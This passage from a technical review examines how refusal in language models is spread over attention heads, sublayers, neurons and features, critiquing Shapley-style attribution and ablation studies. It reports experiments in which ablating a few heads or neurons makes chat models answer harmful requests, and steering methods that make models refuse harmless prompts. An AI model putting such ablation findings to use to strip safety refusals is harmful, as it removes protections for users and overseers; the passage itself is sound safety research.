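In a 2020 paper, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues pointed out that there is no neutral way to remove a feature. Predicting the missing value from the remaining features can give credit to a feature the model ignores, because that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Drawing the missing value independently gives the model combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. The first problem mostly disappears for a language model's components, because the usual forms of ablation don't predict a head's output from the other heads. The second problem still fully applies, because no prompt produces the activations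 of a model with half its heads removed.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods satisfying efficiency and linearity can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether changing a feature would raise the output. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva constructed classifiers in which features that are irrelevant to a prediction get larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and relevant features can get zero. Two small games show how similar failures arise with components:

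| Refusal score | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| neither component working | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 4 | 2 |
| B alone | 4 | 4 |
| both | 3 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **1.5** | **0** |
| Change when A is removed from the intact model | +1 | +2 |

In the first model, A has a positive Shapley value, but removing it from the intact model makes refusal stronger. In the second, A's Shapley value is zero because A raises the score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in the other.

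Both failures occur only when a component's effect changes sign. If restoring a component never lowers the score, a Shapley value of zero means the component makes no difference in any coalition. Real heads can break this condition. In the name task, L9H6 raises the margin in some contexts and lowers it in others. An experimenter who wants to know the effect of one particular removal can measure it directly instead of inferring it from a Shapley value.

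### The replacement value defines the game

Kumar's second problem matters more for interactions than for single effects, because the replacement value can change an interaction's sign. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give an example that is simple enough to check by hand. The model computes

$$f(x_p, x_q) = w\,(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$$

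and the input is $x_p = 3$, $x_q = 4$, so the output is $w$. The first two columns below use their replacement values. The third applies another pair to the same function.

| Replacement for $x_p$ and $x_q$ | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of the empty set | 0 | $2w$ | $-6w$ |
| Dividend of $p$ | 0 | $-4w$ | $4w$ |
| Dividend of $q$ | 0 | $-3w$ | $9w$ |
| Dividend of the pair | $w$ | $6w$ | $-6w$ |
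| Shapley values of $p$ and $q$ | $0.5w$ and $0.5w$ | $-w$ and 0 | $w$ and $6w$ |

Each column adds up to the same output. With replacement values $b_p$ and $b_q$, the dividend of the pair is $w(x_p - b_p)(x_q - b_q)$, which changes sign when one replacement value moves to the other side of the actual value it replaces. If $w$ is positive, the players are synergistic in the first two columns and redundant in the third, although the model is the same.

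Ren and colleagues regard the first column as correct because its replacement values switch off the whole pattern without creating new patterns. They prove that $m'$ wrong replacement values can turn one pattern of this product form into as many as $2^{m'}$ patterns. To avoid this, they search for the replacement values that give the simplest set of dividends.

They also measured how much of the original effects remained after masking, plus any new effects, in two image datasets. Lower scores are better. Zeros scored 1.17 and 0.66, averages 0.30 and 0.80, and the learned values 0.22 and 0.12. Neither zeros nor averages were reliably better. The learned values had an advantage because the search had selected them for simplicity.

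Li and Janson choose the replacement on different grounds. They distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put it in a state that training never produced. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

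$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is the prediction with the output of A set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No constant carries information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond this minimum to spoofing. For the median component in the name task, substituting the best constant did a third as much damage as substituting the component's average output, and 18 percent as much as substituting its output from another random prompt. By this measure, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments is due to spoofing.

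With this method, the best constant for head A depends on which other components are removed. An experimenter who removes A and B together can therefore either keep the constants fitted to the single removals or fit new ones. If damage is measured by the same $\mathcal{L}$ used to fit the constants, refitting can only lower the joint damage, which lowers $I_d$ and makes the pair look less redundant. Fitting new constants for every coalition would also take far more computation than ordinary ablation.

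Like mean ablation, this method can hide a head's role in refusal if the experimenter uses only harmful prompts, because the best constant may be one that pushes the model to refuse. Including harmless prompts would penalise such a constant for making the model refuse requests it normally answers.

### How stable are circuit scores?

Circuit scores in the third sense depend on similar choices. For the name task, the usual measure is the circuit's average margin as a percentage of the intact model's, or $100 \times v(C)/v(N)$. Wang and colleagues obtained 87 percent for their circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that reasonable changes to the method could push the score above 100 percent or below 0:

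- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing average outputs with outputs from another prompt lowered it.
- Ablating components at every word position, instead of only where the circuit didn't claim a role for them, also lowered it.
- Averaging the percentages of individual prompts, instead of dividing one average margin by the other, raised it.

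Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions. The version of the test closest to this description gave a median score well over 100 percent. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100 percent can combine prompts on which the circuit does far too much with others on which it does far too little. Each of the seven earlier studies that the paper compared had used a different combination of methods.

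The method used to remove a part affects which circuit is correct, not just how the circuit is measured, even when the model's program is known. The paper shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries information about word position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with zeros destroys the information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the signal is instead replaced with the one from another input, nothing changes, and the connection can be left out. An earlier study had concluded that three search methods failed to recover the circuit fully, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search.

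### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A value function averaged over harmful prompts also doesn't measure the model's behaviour on other prompts. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an average can miss. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a harmful answer, then tested methods that repair such failures by steering the model's activations towards refusal, without removing any components.

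For each harmful prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 similar but harmless prompts, five that kept its structure and five that reused its alarming words. They tested four steering methods on four of the models and checked general ability with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

One method steers only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the exam score by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model didn't refuse fell from 97 to 71 percent. Another method, which steers on every prompt, raised Gemma 3 4B's refusals of the original prompts and their harmful variants from 18 to 87 percent, but the share of harmless neighbours not refused fell from 99 to 28 percent. This second method would look very successful if it were tested only on harmful prompts.

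Component scores have the same limitation. Suppose one head adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts only, while another adds 3 on every prompt. The two heads get the same score in a game scored only on harmful prompts, even though only the first responds to harm. Scoring the same coalitions on harmless neighbours would distinguish them. It would also show whether two heads that seem synergistic jointly help the model recognise harm or just make it refuse more often.

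### One signed number or three

A single pair score can be zero for components that plainly interact, as in the model where any two of three are enough. Aghilar and colleagues think the problem lies in using one signed number at all, because it can't convey how much of a component's contribution is unique, redundant or synergistic. They propose three numbers instead. Let $g_A(T) = v(T \cup A) - v(T)$ be what A adds when the components in $T$ are working. Then

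$$U_A = \min_T g_A(T), \qquad R_A = g_A(\varnothing) - U_A, \qquad S_A = \max_T g_A(T) - g_A(\varnothing)$$

Uniqueness $U_A$ is A's contribution in its least favourable context. Redundancy $R_A$ is how far that falls below what A adds alone, and synergy $S_A$ is how far the most favourable context rises above it. The three add up to A's largest contribution. For the models used earlier, they are:

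| | Any one is enough | Any two are enough | All three are needed | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's contribution alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| with one other working | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| with both others working | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Uniqueness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike order-2 Faith-Shap, the measure separates the "any two" model from the additive one. But it gives the "any two" model the same numbers as the model that needs all three components, although the first still refuses after losing one component and the second doesn't. This happens because the measure counts redundancy as a drop from what A adds alone, and A alone adds nothing in the "any two" model. Reporting A's contribution to the intact model as a fourth number would distinguish these two models.

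Aghilar and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about the three-way XOR described earlier, in which no single input or pair has a dividend. When a random bit replaces each missing input, the triple's dividend is +1/2 or −1/2. According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap score every pair zero, while the Shapley interaction index scores each pair +1/4 or −1/4.

The pair scores are zero only if the indices are computed up to order 3. The scores then equal the dividends, and the triple gets its own score of ±1/2, so no interaction is lost. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives each pair ±1/4, because both spread the triple's dividend over the pairs. The theorem does support the narrower claim that a reader who sees only a pair score can't tell whether it came from that pair or from a larger set.

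The experiments on artificial data are also less favourable than the headline figures. For networks trained on the XOR task, the paper reports that the three-part measure recovers up to 412 times as much signal as pair scores. The theorem's values, a synergy of 1/2 and a pair score of 1/4, would give a ratio of only 2. The difference might arise because pair scores of opposite sign cancel when averaged over different inputs. On a second dataset with a known structure, the estimates correlated strongly with the truth for uniqueness (0.98) and for synergy between pairs (0.91), but weakly for redundancy (0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs). Poor redundancy estimates are a serious weakness for work on refusal, where hidden backups are a main concern.

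The most relevant experiment is the ten-head game on the name task, described earlier. Six of the heads show the range of results:

| Head | Role | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy | Effect with the other nine ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| L9H6 | name mover | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| L10H0 | name mover | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 | −0.24 |
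| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| L4H11 | previous token | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 | −0.02 |

L8H6 raises the margin in every context, by between 0.32 and 1.82. L9H6 raises it by at most 0.19 and in one context lowers it by 1.21. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to backup behaviour, but Wang and colleagues classified L9H6 as a name mover. A backup that isn't needed should also have roughly no effect, not a large negative one.

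L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, the three heads mentioned earlier, have little or slightly harmful effect alone but strong synergy. Aghilar and colleagues call them nearly invisible to activation patching, but this is true only when one head is left working and the other nine are ablated. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched clean activations into a corrupted run, L9H9 had the largest effect of any head, probably because its clean activation already reflected the effects of the S-inhibition heads.

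The researchers predicted that pairs of heads with the same role would be mostly redundant and pairs with different roles mostly synergistic. They report that both predictions held, but their averages contradict the first. Synergy was larger than redundancy among the name movers (0.27 against 0.17) and among the S-inhibition heads (0.20 against 0.04). The averages fit the second prediction better. Induction and S-inhibition heads, which work in sequence, had a synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. The clearest redundancy, 0.23 with no synergy, was between the duplicate token head and the induction head, which are classed as different roles but both help detect the repeated name.

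The researchers then enlarged the game to 26 heads. Pairs with the same role were now slightly more redundant than synergistic (0.24 against 0.20 for name movers, and 0.16 against 0.15 for S-inhibition heads). The effect of L8H6 with all the other players ablated fell from 0.47 to 0.02, and its synergy rose from 1.35 to 2.57. The model and the task were the same, but measuring a head alone now meant ablating 16 more heads, which left the model much more damaged.

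## Evidence from attention heads, layers and neurons in refusal

Altering one attention head out of 1,024 stopped most refusals in one small chat model. In another, suppressing the refusal signal from more than half of the relevant sublayers stopped almost none. The experimenters altered different kinds of component in different ways, so these results conflict less than they seem to. But very few experiments on refusal compare the effect of removing several components together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so there is better evidence about which components matter than about how they interact.

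### One head in Llama 2

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by how far ablating it shifts the model's output on a harmful prompt $x$. Their safety head importance score, or Ships, is a KL divergence:

$$\text{Ships}(x,h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p_{\setminus h}(x)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $p_{\setminus h}(x)$ is the distribution with head $h$ ablated. Ablating the highest-scoring head for each harmful prompt raised the average attack success rate over three sets of prompts from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a chat model built from the same base model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

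The Llama result depends on the prompt format. Zhou and colleagues used a bare query-and-answer format for this test. With Meta's official format and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful prompts, and the ablated model answered a little over 30% of them. Their judge was also crude. It counted any answer containing a listed phrase, such as "However" or "In fact", as a refusal, and it counted very short or repetitive answers as harmless.

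The kind of ablation made an even larger difference. One kind makes the head attend equally to every position available to it, as in Qu and colleagues' experiments, while the other shrinks the head's output almost to zero. The table gives the rise in attack success on one prompt set when Zhou and colleagues chose the heads for the whole set instead of for each prompt.

| Heads ablated | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
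|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, equal attention | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2, output near zero | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Vicuna, equal attention | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Vicuna, output near zero | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the important heads extract information about harm, and that equal attention prevents this. The head's unusual output may instead mislead later components, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two ablations picked out almost entirely different heads in Llama 2. A better test would be to shrink the output of the head that mattered most under equal attention. If the model still refused, it would not need that head's normal output.

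In the early experiments, Llama-2-7b-chat kept refusing after its six strongest heads were ablated. This doesn't contradict the 0.64 figure, because those experiments used a different test to choose the heads and a different method to ablate them.

### What the score and the group search can miss

A KL divergence is never negative, so you can't tell from a head's Ships score whether it supports or opposes refusal. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9. Ablating one head lowers this to 0.5, and ablating another raises it to 0.999. If refusing and complying are the only outcomes, both heads score 0.37. A head can also score highly if ablating it only changes the wording of a refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model which nearly always refuses can only move towards compliance. This is roughly true of large changes in behaviour, but not of changes in the output distribution.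 They also checked the selected heads by generating answers, so the attack success rates don't have this weakness.

To find groups of heads, they used a second score, which measures how far an ablation rotates the main directions of variation in the last layer's activations across all the harmful prompts. This score has no sign either. Their search, Sahara, starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds the head that produces the largest rotation when ablated together with the heads already in the group.

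Sahara is a greedy search: it adds the best single head to the group at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Choosing five heads out of 1,024 this way takes 5,110 measurements, while testing every possible group of five would take 9.3 trillion. Because the search tests each candidate with the current group ablated, it can find a backup for a head it has already chosen. But it first has to choose one of the two, and each looks unimportant while the other is intact.

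Suppose that removing head A or head B alone causes no damage, removing both causes damage of 6, and removing an unrelated head C causes damage of 1. A search that picks two heads one at a time picks C first. A and B then each score the same as a head with no effect, so the search ends with damage of about 1 and misses the pair. It also tends to miss one head of an AND pair, because removing the second head adds no damage once the first is gone.

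Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that safety heads work together, but their group results don't test this. They report the damage from removing progressively larger groups of heads, but not the damage from removing each added head alone. In Llama 2, the score also can't rise much when a second head is removed, because removing the first already produces harmful responses to most of the prompts. The decline after three heads can be explained by their finding that removing more heads sometimes makes the model produce nonsense, which their judge counts as harmless.

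### Heads that write refusal, and training that spreads it

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction at the last token of a harmful prompt. They removed the top-ranked heads in four chat models and had a safety classifier judge the answers to 50 harmful prompts. Removing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered a request about poisoning food with 50 of its 1,024 heads removed.

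This is weaker concentration than one head in 1,024. At around 200 removals, the models produced very short or incoherent text. Replies from Qwen-7B-Chat that it was sorry but wasn't sure what the user meant rose from 4 percent of its answers after 100 removals to 46 percent after 200. A search for refusal phrases would have counted those replies as recovered refusals.

Huang and colleagues' important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues' were mostly in early ones. The two scores would produce this difference even if both were measuring the same mechanism, because an early head that detects harm and passes the information on has a large effect on the output but may write little along the refusal direction. Chu and colleagues' detection and refusal heads, described earlier, fit this arrangement. If later heads depend on an early head, they are closer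 to an AND pair with it than to backups for it. Huang and colleagues' score also ignores sign, so it ranks a head that writes against refusal as highly as one that writes equally strongly for it.

They then tried to make refusal less concentrated. They fine-tuned each model to reproduce its own responses to 256 harmful instructions while switching off a random half of its heads, and to reproduce its normal answers to harmless instructions with every head working. The original models gave in to four strong attacks most of the time, and the fine-tuned ones rarely did:

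| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before, range over four attacks | 38–100% | 74–100% | 81–100% | 75–100% |
| Harmful answers after | 0–0.7% | 0–1.3% | 0–2% | 0.7–21% |
| MMLU score before and after | 46.4, 45.6 | 65.0, 63.8 | 54.2, 53.2 | 69.9, 70.0 |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused, before and after | 79.1%, 81.1% | 62.6%, 60.2% | 54.3%, 54.2% | 14.5%, 13.3% |

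The last row shows that the models didn't resist attacks simply by refusing more of everything. After the training, harmful answers also rose much more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed top-ranked heads.

The table compares the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with models given the same fine-tuning with every head working, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching heads off during fine-tuning. The slower rise under ablation is more direct evidence that refusal came to depend less on the top-ranked heads. But the rise would also be slower if training had moved part of the refusal mechanism into MLPs, which the test left intact. Nor does the test distinguish heads that always contribute to refusal from backup heads that become active only when others are removed. The result makes Wang and colleagues' suspicion that dropout produces backup heads seem more plausible, at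 least when developers apply dropout to whole heads.

### Suppressing refusal in whole sublayers

Siu and colleagues worked with larger units, whole attention and MLP sublayers. They suppressed these components less completely, subtracting only the part of each one's output that lay along the refusal direction. In each of four models, they began by suppressing every component upstream of the layer where the direction worked best. They then stopped suppressing components one at a time, choosing those whose return to normal did least to restore refusal.

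| | Gemma 2 2B | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3 4B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream components | 27 | 29 | 39 | 35 |
| Components selected | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Attack success with all suppressed | 83.4% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| with only the selected ones suppressed | 78.1% | 92.4% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| with only the others suppressed | 1.6% | 3.3% | 34.6% | 17.8% |

The selected components make up 28 to 48 percent of the total. Suppressing them had 88 to 101 percent of the effect of removing the direction once from the residual stream, the comparison Siu and colleagues emphasise. It had 90 to 96 percent of the effect of suppressing every upstream component.

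At the start of the detailed search, after a quick screening step, no component was a bottleneck. Restoring any one candidate while the others stayed suppressed barely changed attack success in any of the models. Siu and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, but the candidates were not redundant in the sense that any one of them was enough for refusal, because restoring one would then have restored refusal completely.

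By the end of the search, restoring any one of the 10 to 13 components still removed cut attack success by more than 5 percentage points. The same components had contributed less earlier, when fewer of the others were working. A component's contribution to refusal therefore grew with the number of other working components. This is synergy, in the range where most components are missing.

The last row of the table also needs careful reading. Siu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 4B and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly, because suppressing the leftover components had some effect in those models. But redundancy between the two groups would make the joint attack success rate higher than the sum of the separate rates. In Qwen3 4B it is lower, at 95 percent against a sum of 120 percent, which is inconsistent with redundancy unless the intact model already answered about a quarter of the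 prompts. Because a rate can't exceed 100 percent, this limit alone would put the joint rate below the sum. In Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, the joint rate is within 4 points of the sum.

How much a component contributes to the refusal direction is a poor guide to its role in refusal here. The selected components supply 50 to 63 percent of the direction, so the others supply a good part of it, yet suppressing the others had almost no effect in two models. In Qwen3 4B, two of the selected MLPs appear to write against refusal, because their output lies further along the direction on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. Reactivating them nevertheless increased refusal by around 10 percentage points.

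The selected set isn't unique either. In more than half of the elimination steps, at least two candidates were practically tied. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of a model's set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. Attack success varied by less than 3 points between versions.

### Adding up neurons

MLP neurons are much smaller units, and for these there is a direct test of additivity. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured refusal as a gap between logits, the average for tokens that begin refusals minus the average for tokens that begin compliant answers. They scored each neuron $n$ as

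$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in its activation when they slightly alter a harmful prompt, and $c_n$ is how strongly its output weights push the gap up or down. Both factors have a sign, so the score can distinguish neurons that push towards refusal from those that push against it.

In Qwen3-4B, ablating the top 50 of 350,208 neurons shrank the gap by 64 percent on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons and by 57 percent on 200 others. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. Ablating the top neurons shrank the gap by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

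Qwen3-4B still refused when the gap was smaller. On 520 harmful prompts, most answers changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the activity was illegal or unethical. Only three complied, and those contained disclaimers. The paper also reports a smaller test in which removing 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The paper doesn't explain why the two results differ, but the smaller test may have counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance.

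The warnings persisted after the removal of 500 neurons, which suggests that something outside those neurons supports them. A freezing test would be needed to establish whether it was already contributing to refusal before the ablation or began contributing only afterwards.

To test additivity, Liu and colleagues removed neurons in pairs and measured the departure from the sum as a share of the joint effect:

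$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{|\Delta F_{ij} - \Delta F_i - \Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in the gap. For the top 15 neurons of Qwen3-4B, $\epsilon$ averaged 0.022 among pairs in which at least one neuron had a measurable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. In two other models, the effects of single neurons were too small for the test to be meaningful.

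Liu and colleagues argue that effects within a layer must add exactly, because neurons in the same layer receive the same input and can't change one another's activations. This is true of the layer's output, but the final gap also depends on how normalization and later layers transform that output, which is presumably why the figure for Llama-3.1-8B is small but not zero.

Liu and colleagues also tested 184 pairs among the top 30 neurons of Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs among the top 20 of Qwen3-4B, each pair spanning two layers. This time they kept the sign of each interaction and summed all the pairs for each of 16 prompts. If interactions explained why single effects fail to predict the joint effect, these sums should have correlated strongly with the shortfall across prompts. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so they conclude that the interactions are noise and don't combine into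 a coherent correction.

Sixteen prompts are too few to support that conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.20 runs from about −0.33 to 0.63, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The table of these results also isn't labelled with a behaviour. It is probably refusal, because the main text cites the table in support of the refusal measurements in Qwen3-4B, but the result doesn't extend to the paper's other behaviours. For sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, removing one neuron changed the answer to one prompt, removing another changed the answers to two, and removing both changed the answers to five.

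Small interactions between pairs can add up in a large group. If each of 50 neurons lowered the gap by 1 and each of their 1,225 pairs lowered it by a further 0.01, the pairs would add 12.25 to the neurons' total of 50. Joint removals in Qwen3-4B suggest departures from additivity of about this size or less. Liu and colleagues split the 50 neurons into those that promote refusal and those that suppress compliance, and removing both groups together had an effect within 12.6 percent of the sum of their separate effects.

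In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 50, 200 and 1,000 neurons had 1.11, 1.22 and 1.37 times the effect predicted from the neurons' direct contributions. This growing excess could reflect redundancy, or it could come from each neuron's indirect effects on later layers, which the prediction leaves out. Removing 1,000 neurons also degraded about half of the answers.

All the pair tests started from highly ranked neurons, so they could miss neurons that back each other up. The filter for measurable effects would also exclude such pairs from the Qwen3-4B average. The tests therefore provide evidence that the effects of strong neurons are nearly additive in one model, but they provide little evidence about hidden backups.

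### How refusal circuits differ with training

Some of the differences between models come from how developers trained them. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models to refuse, using three methods: imitating refusals, imitating refusals preceded by a chain of reasoning, and ORPO, which trains a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. They then patched heads and MLPs one at a time in the most influential layers, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

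After Llama-3.1-8B was trained by plain imitation, its strongest component was a head that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33 on a normalized scale. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP that promoted refusal, with an effect of +0.90. After ORPO, smaller effects were spread over several MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated after every training method. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so used a different set of prompts.

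Gemma-2-9B was distinctive because, after plain imitation or ORPO, every component tested had a positive effect of similar size, between 0.24 and 0.47. Nguyen and colleagues call this redundant encoding, and cite the Hydra effect to explain why steering a single head had little effect on Gemma's refusals.

Similar individual effects don't show that components overlap or compensate for one another. Components whose effects add independently could produce the same pattern, and so could a chain in which each component passes the same signal to the next. Patching two components together would help distinguish overlap from addition, and freezing the others during steering would test for compensation. The similarity of the effects does explain why Gemma's rankings were unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation was 0.45 after imitation and 0.39 after ORPO,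 compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning, where the effects differed more.

Base models, which have learned to predict text but have received no safety training, can already refuse some harmful prompts. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for refusal circuits in three such models, which refused between 16 and 48 percent of harmful prompts. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for each row of the MLP weight matrices. The training favoured a small set of rows such that the model would refuse with only those rows on and comply with only those rows off.

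The resulting circuits contained less than 1 percent of the rows. On a test set that the search hadn't used, the models refused every harmful prompt with only the circuit's rows switched on and none with only the circuit switched off. On another benchmark, ablating the circuit raised attack success from 33–48 percent to 88–91 percent, a much larger increase than ablating the same number of random rows produced.

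The ablation result is good evidence that the models need those rows to refuse. The perfect refusal rate is weaker evidence about how the intact models work, because Yu and colleagues trained the switches to produce it. A circuit that refuses 100 percent of prompts when the whole model refuses 16 percent doesn't behave like the model. A network with nearly all its MLP rows switched off might also refuse harmless requests, and the table of refusal rates doesn't cover those requests.

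When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, the circuits overlapped by only 0.26 on average, measured as the number of rows two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. But this overlap is far above chance, since two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.004. If two circuits are equally large, an overlap of 0.26 means they share about 41 percent of their rows.

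The ablation results are also evidence against the two circuits being independent backups. If the second circuit could produce refusal in the full model without the first, removing the first should have left refusals in place. It didn't, at least in the base models, although more than half of the second circuit would have remained. A shared core that both circuits need would explain this result. Removing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would test this explanation.

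Yu and colleagues also followed one model through the early stages of safety training. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 0.98 to 0.78, which they interpret as gradual change. Some of this overlap arises because each search started from the previous circuit, so the figures aren't comparable with the 0.26 from independent searches.

It is also uncertain where in the model refusal training makes its changes. Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights back into an aligned model and found that it stayed nearly as safe. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training and found that all the largest weight changes were in attention, and none of them were in the 50 neurons they had identified. If refusal training works mainly through attention, restoring the base attention weights should have reduced safety more than it did. The model families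 may differ, or other trained components may compensate when the attention changes are undone.

### A sum with a threshold

Much of this evidence fits a simple account in which the components' contributions add up and the model refuses when the total is high enough. For example, 30 components might each add 0.4 to the log-odds of refusal, raising them from −6 to 6.

| Components working | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
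|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| 29 | 5.6 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 0.119 |
| 1 | −5.6 | 0.004 |
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.002 |

As with the two heads in the earlier example, the effects add on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. Removing one component seems to do nothing, and so does restoring one when the others are gone. Removing ten lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, and removing ten more lowers it by another 76. Siu and colleagues' results look similar. Single components restored nothing at the start of their search but mattered by the end, and in two models the leftover components made little difference although they supplied a good part of the direction. Attack success rates alone can't show whether the components interact beyond adding their effects on the log-odds scale.

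Addition can't fully explain how the components combine, though. Zhou and colleagues' single head had far too large an effect to be one of many equal contributors, so either later components depend on it or its altered output disrupts them. The 26 percent departures from additivity between layers in Llama-3.1-8B, measured on logits, also suggest that some components change what others do. Removing a neuron usually changes the residual stream much less than removing a sublayer, and the bound from activation patching allows only small interactions when the changes are small. The effects of neurons can therefore look additive even in a model where the effects of sublayers are not.

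To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to remove components jointly and measure the effect on log-odds. Harsanyi dividends or a Shapley interaction index could then summarise the results. No published study appears to have computed either for the components behind refusal. Siu and colleagues considered Shapley values but rejected them because they require that a coalition's value not depend on the order in which its members join. They point out that, in the residual stream, a later component may be redundant when certain earlier ones are present and necessary when they are absent.

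That objection confuses the order in which the layers run with the order in which an experimenter switches components on or off. A transformer always runs its layers in the same sequence, so a given set of working components has the same score whichever order the experimenter used. The dependence that Siu and colleagues describe is an interaction of the kind the indices measure.

Computing time is a better reason not to score every coalition, but it rules this out only for Gemma. Their runs took between one and four minutes each, so scoring every coalition of Gemma's 27 upstream components would take at least 255 years. The ten components they selected in Mistral have only 1,024 coalitions, which would take less than three days to score at four minutes a run.

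## Evidence from directions and learned features

A model's architecture defines its heads, sublayers and neurons. A direction or a learned feature is instead a pattern in the residual stream, and many heads and MLPs may write to it. Experiments on these patterns measure how signals interact, regardless of which components produce them. One such experiment comes closer than any on heads or neurons to showing dormant backups for refusal becoming active.

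### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For each dictionary entry $i$ it computes a feature activation $z_i$, which is zero for most entries on any given token, and multiplies it by a fixed vector $d_i$. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as violence or legal language. The sum never matches $h$ exactly, so experimenters keep the leftover error when they ablate a set of features $S$:

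$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

Ablating an inactive feature subtracts nothing because $z_i$ is zero, so the ablation can have an effect only if some other change activates the feature first.

### Silent features that mattered

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for features whose removal ends refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched separately for each of 861 harmful prompts. Each search started with a pool of features whose vectors point along the refusal direction, large enough that ablating the whole pool made the model answer. They then restored small random blocks of features and kept a block if restoring it changed the probability that the answer began with "I". Because much of the pool was ablated during each test, the search could find backup features that removing one feature from an intact model would miss. But it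 ignored whether the probability rose or fell, so it could also keep features that work against refusal.

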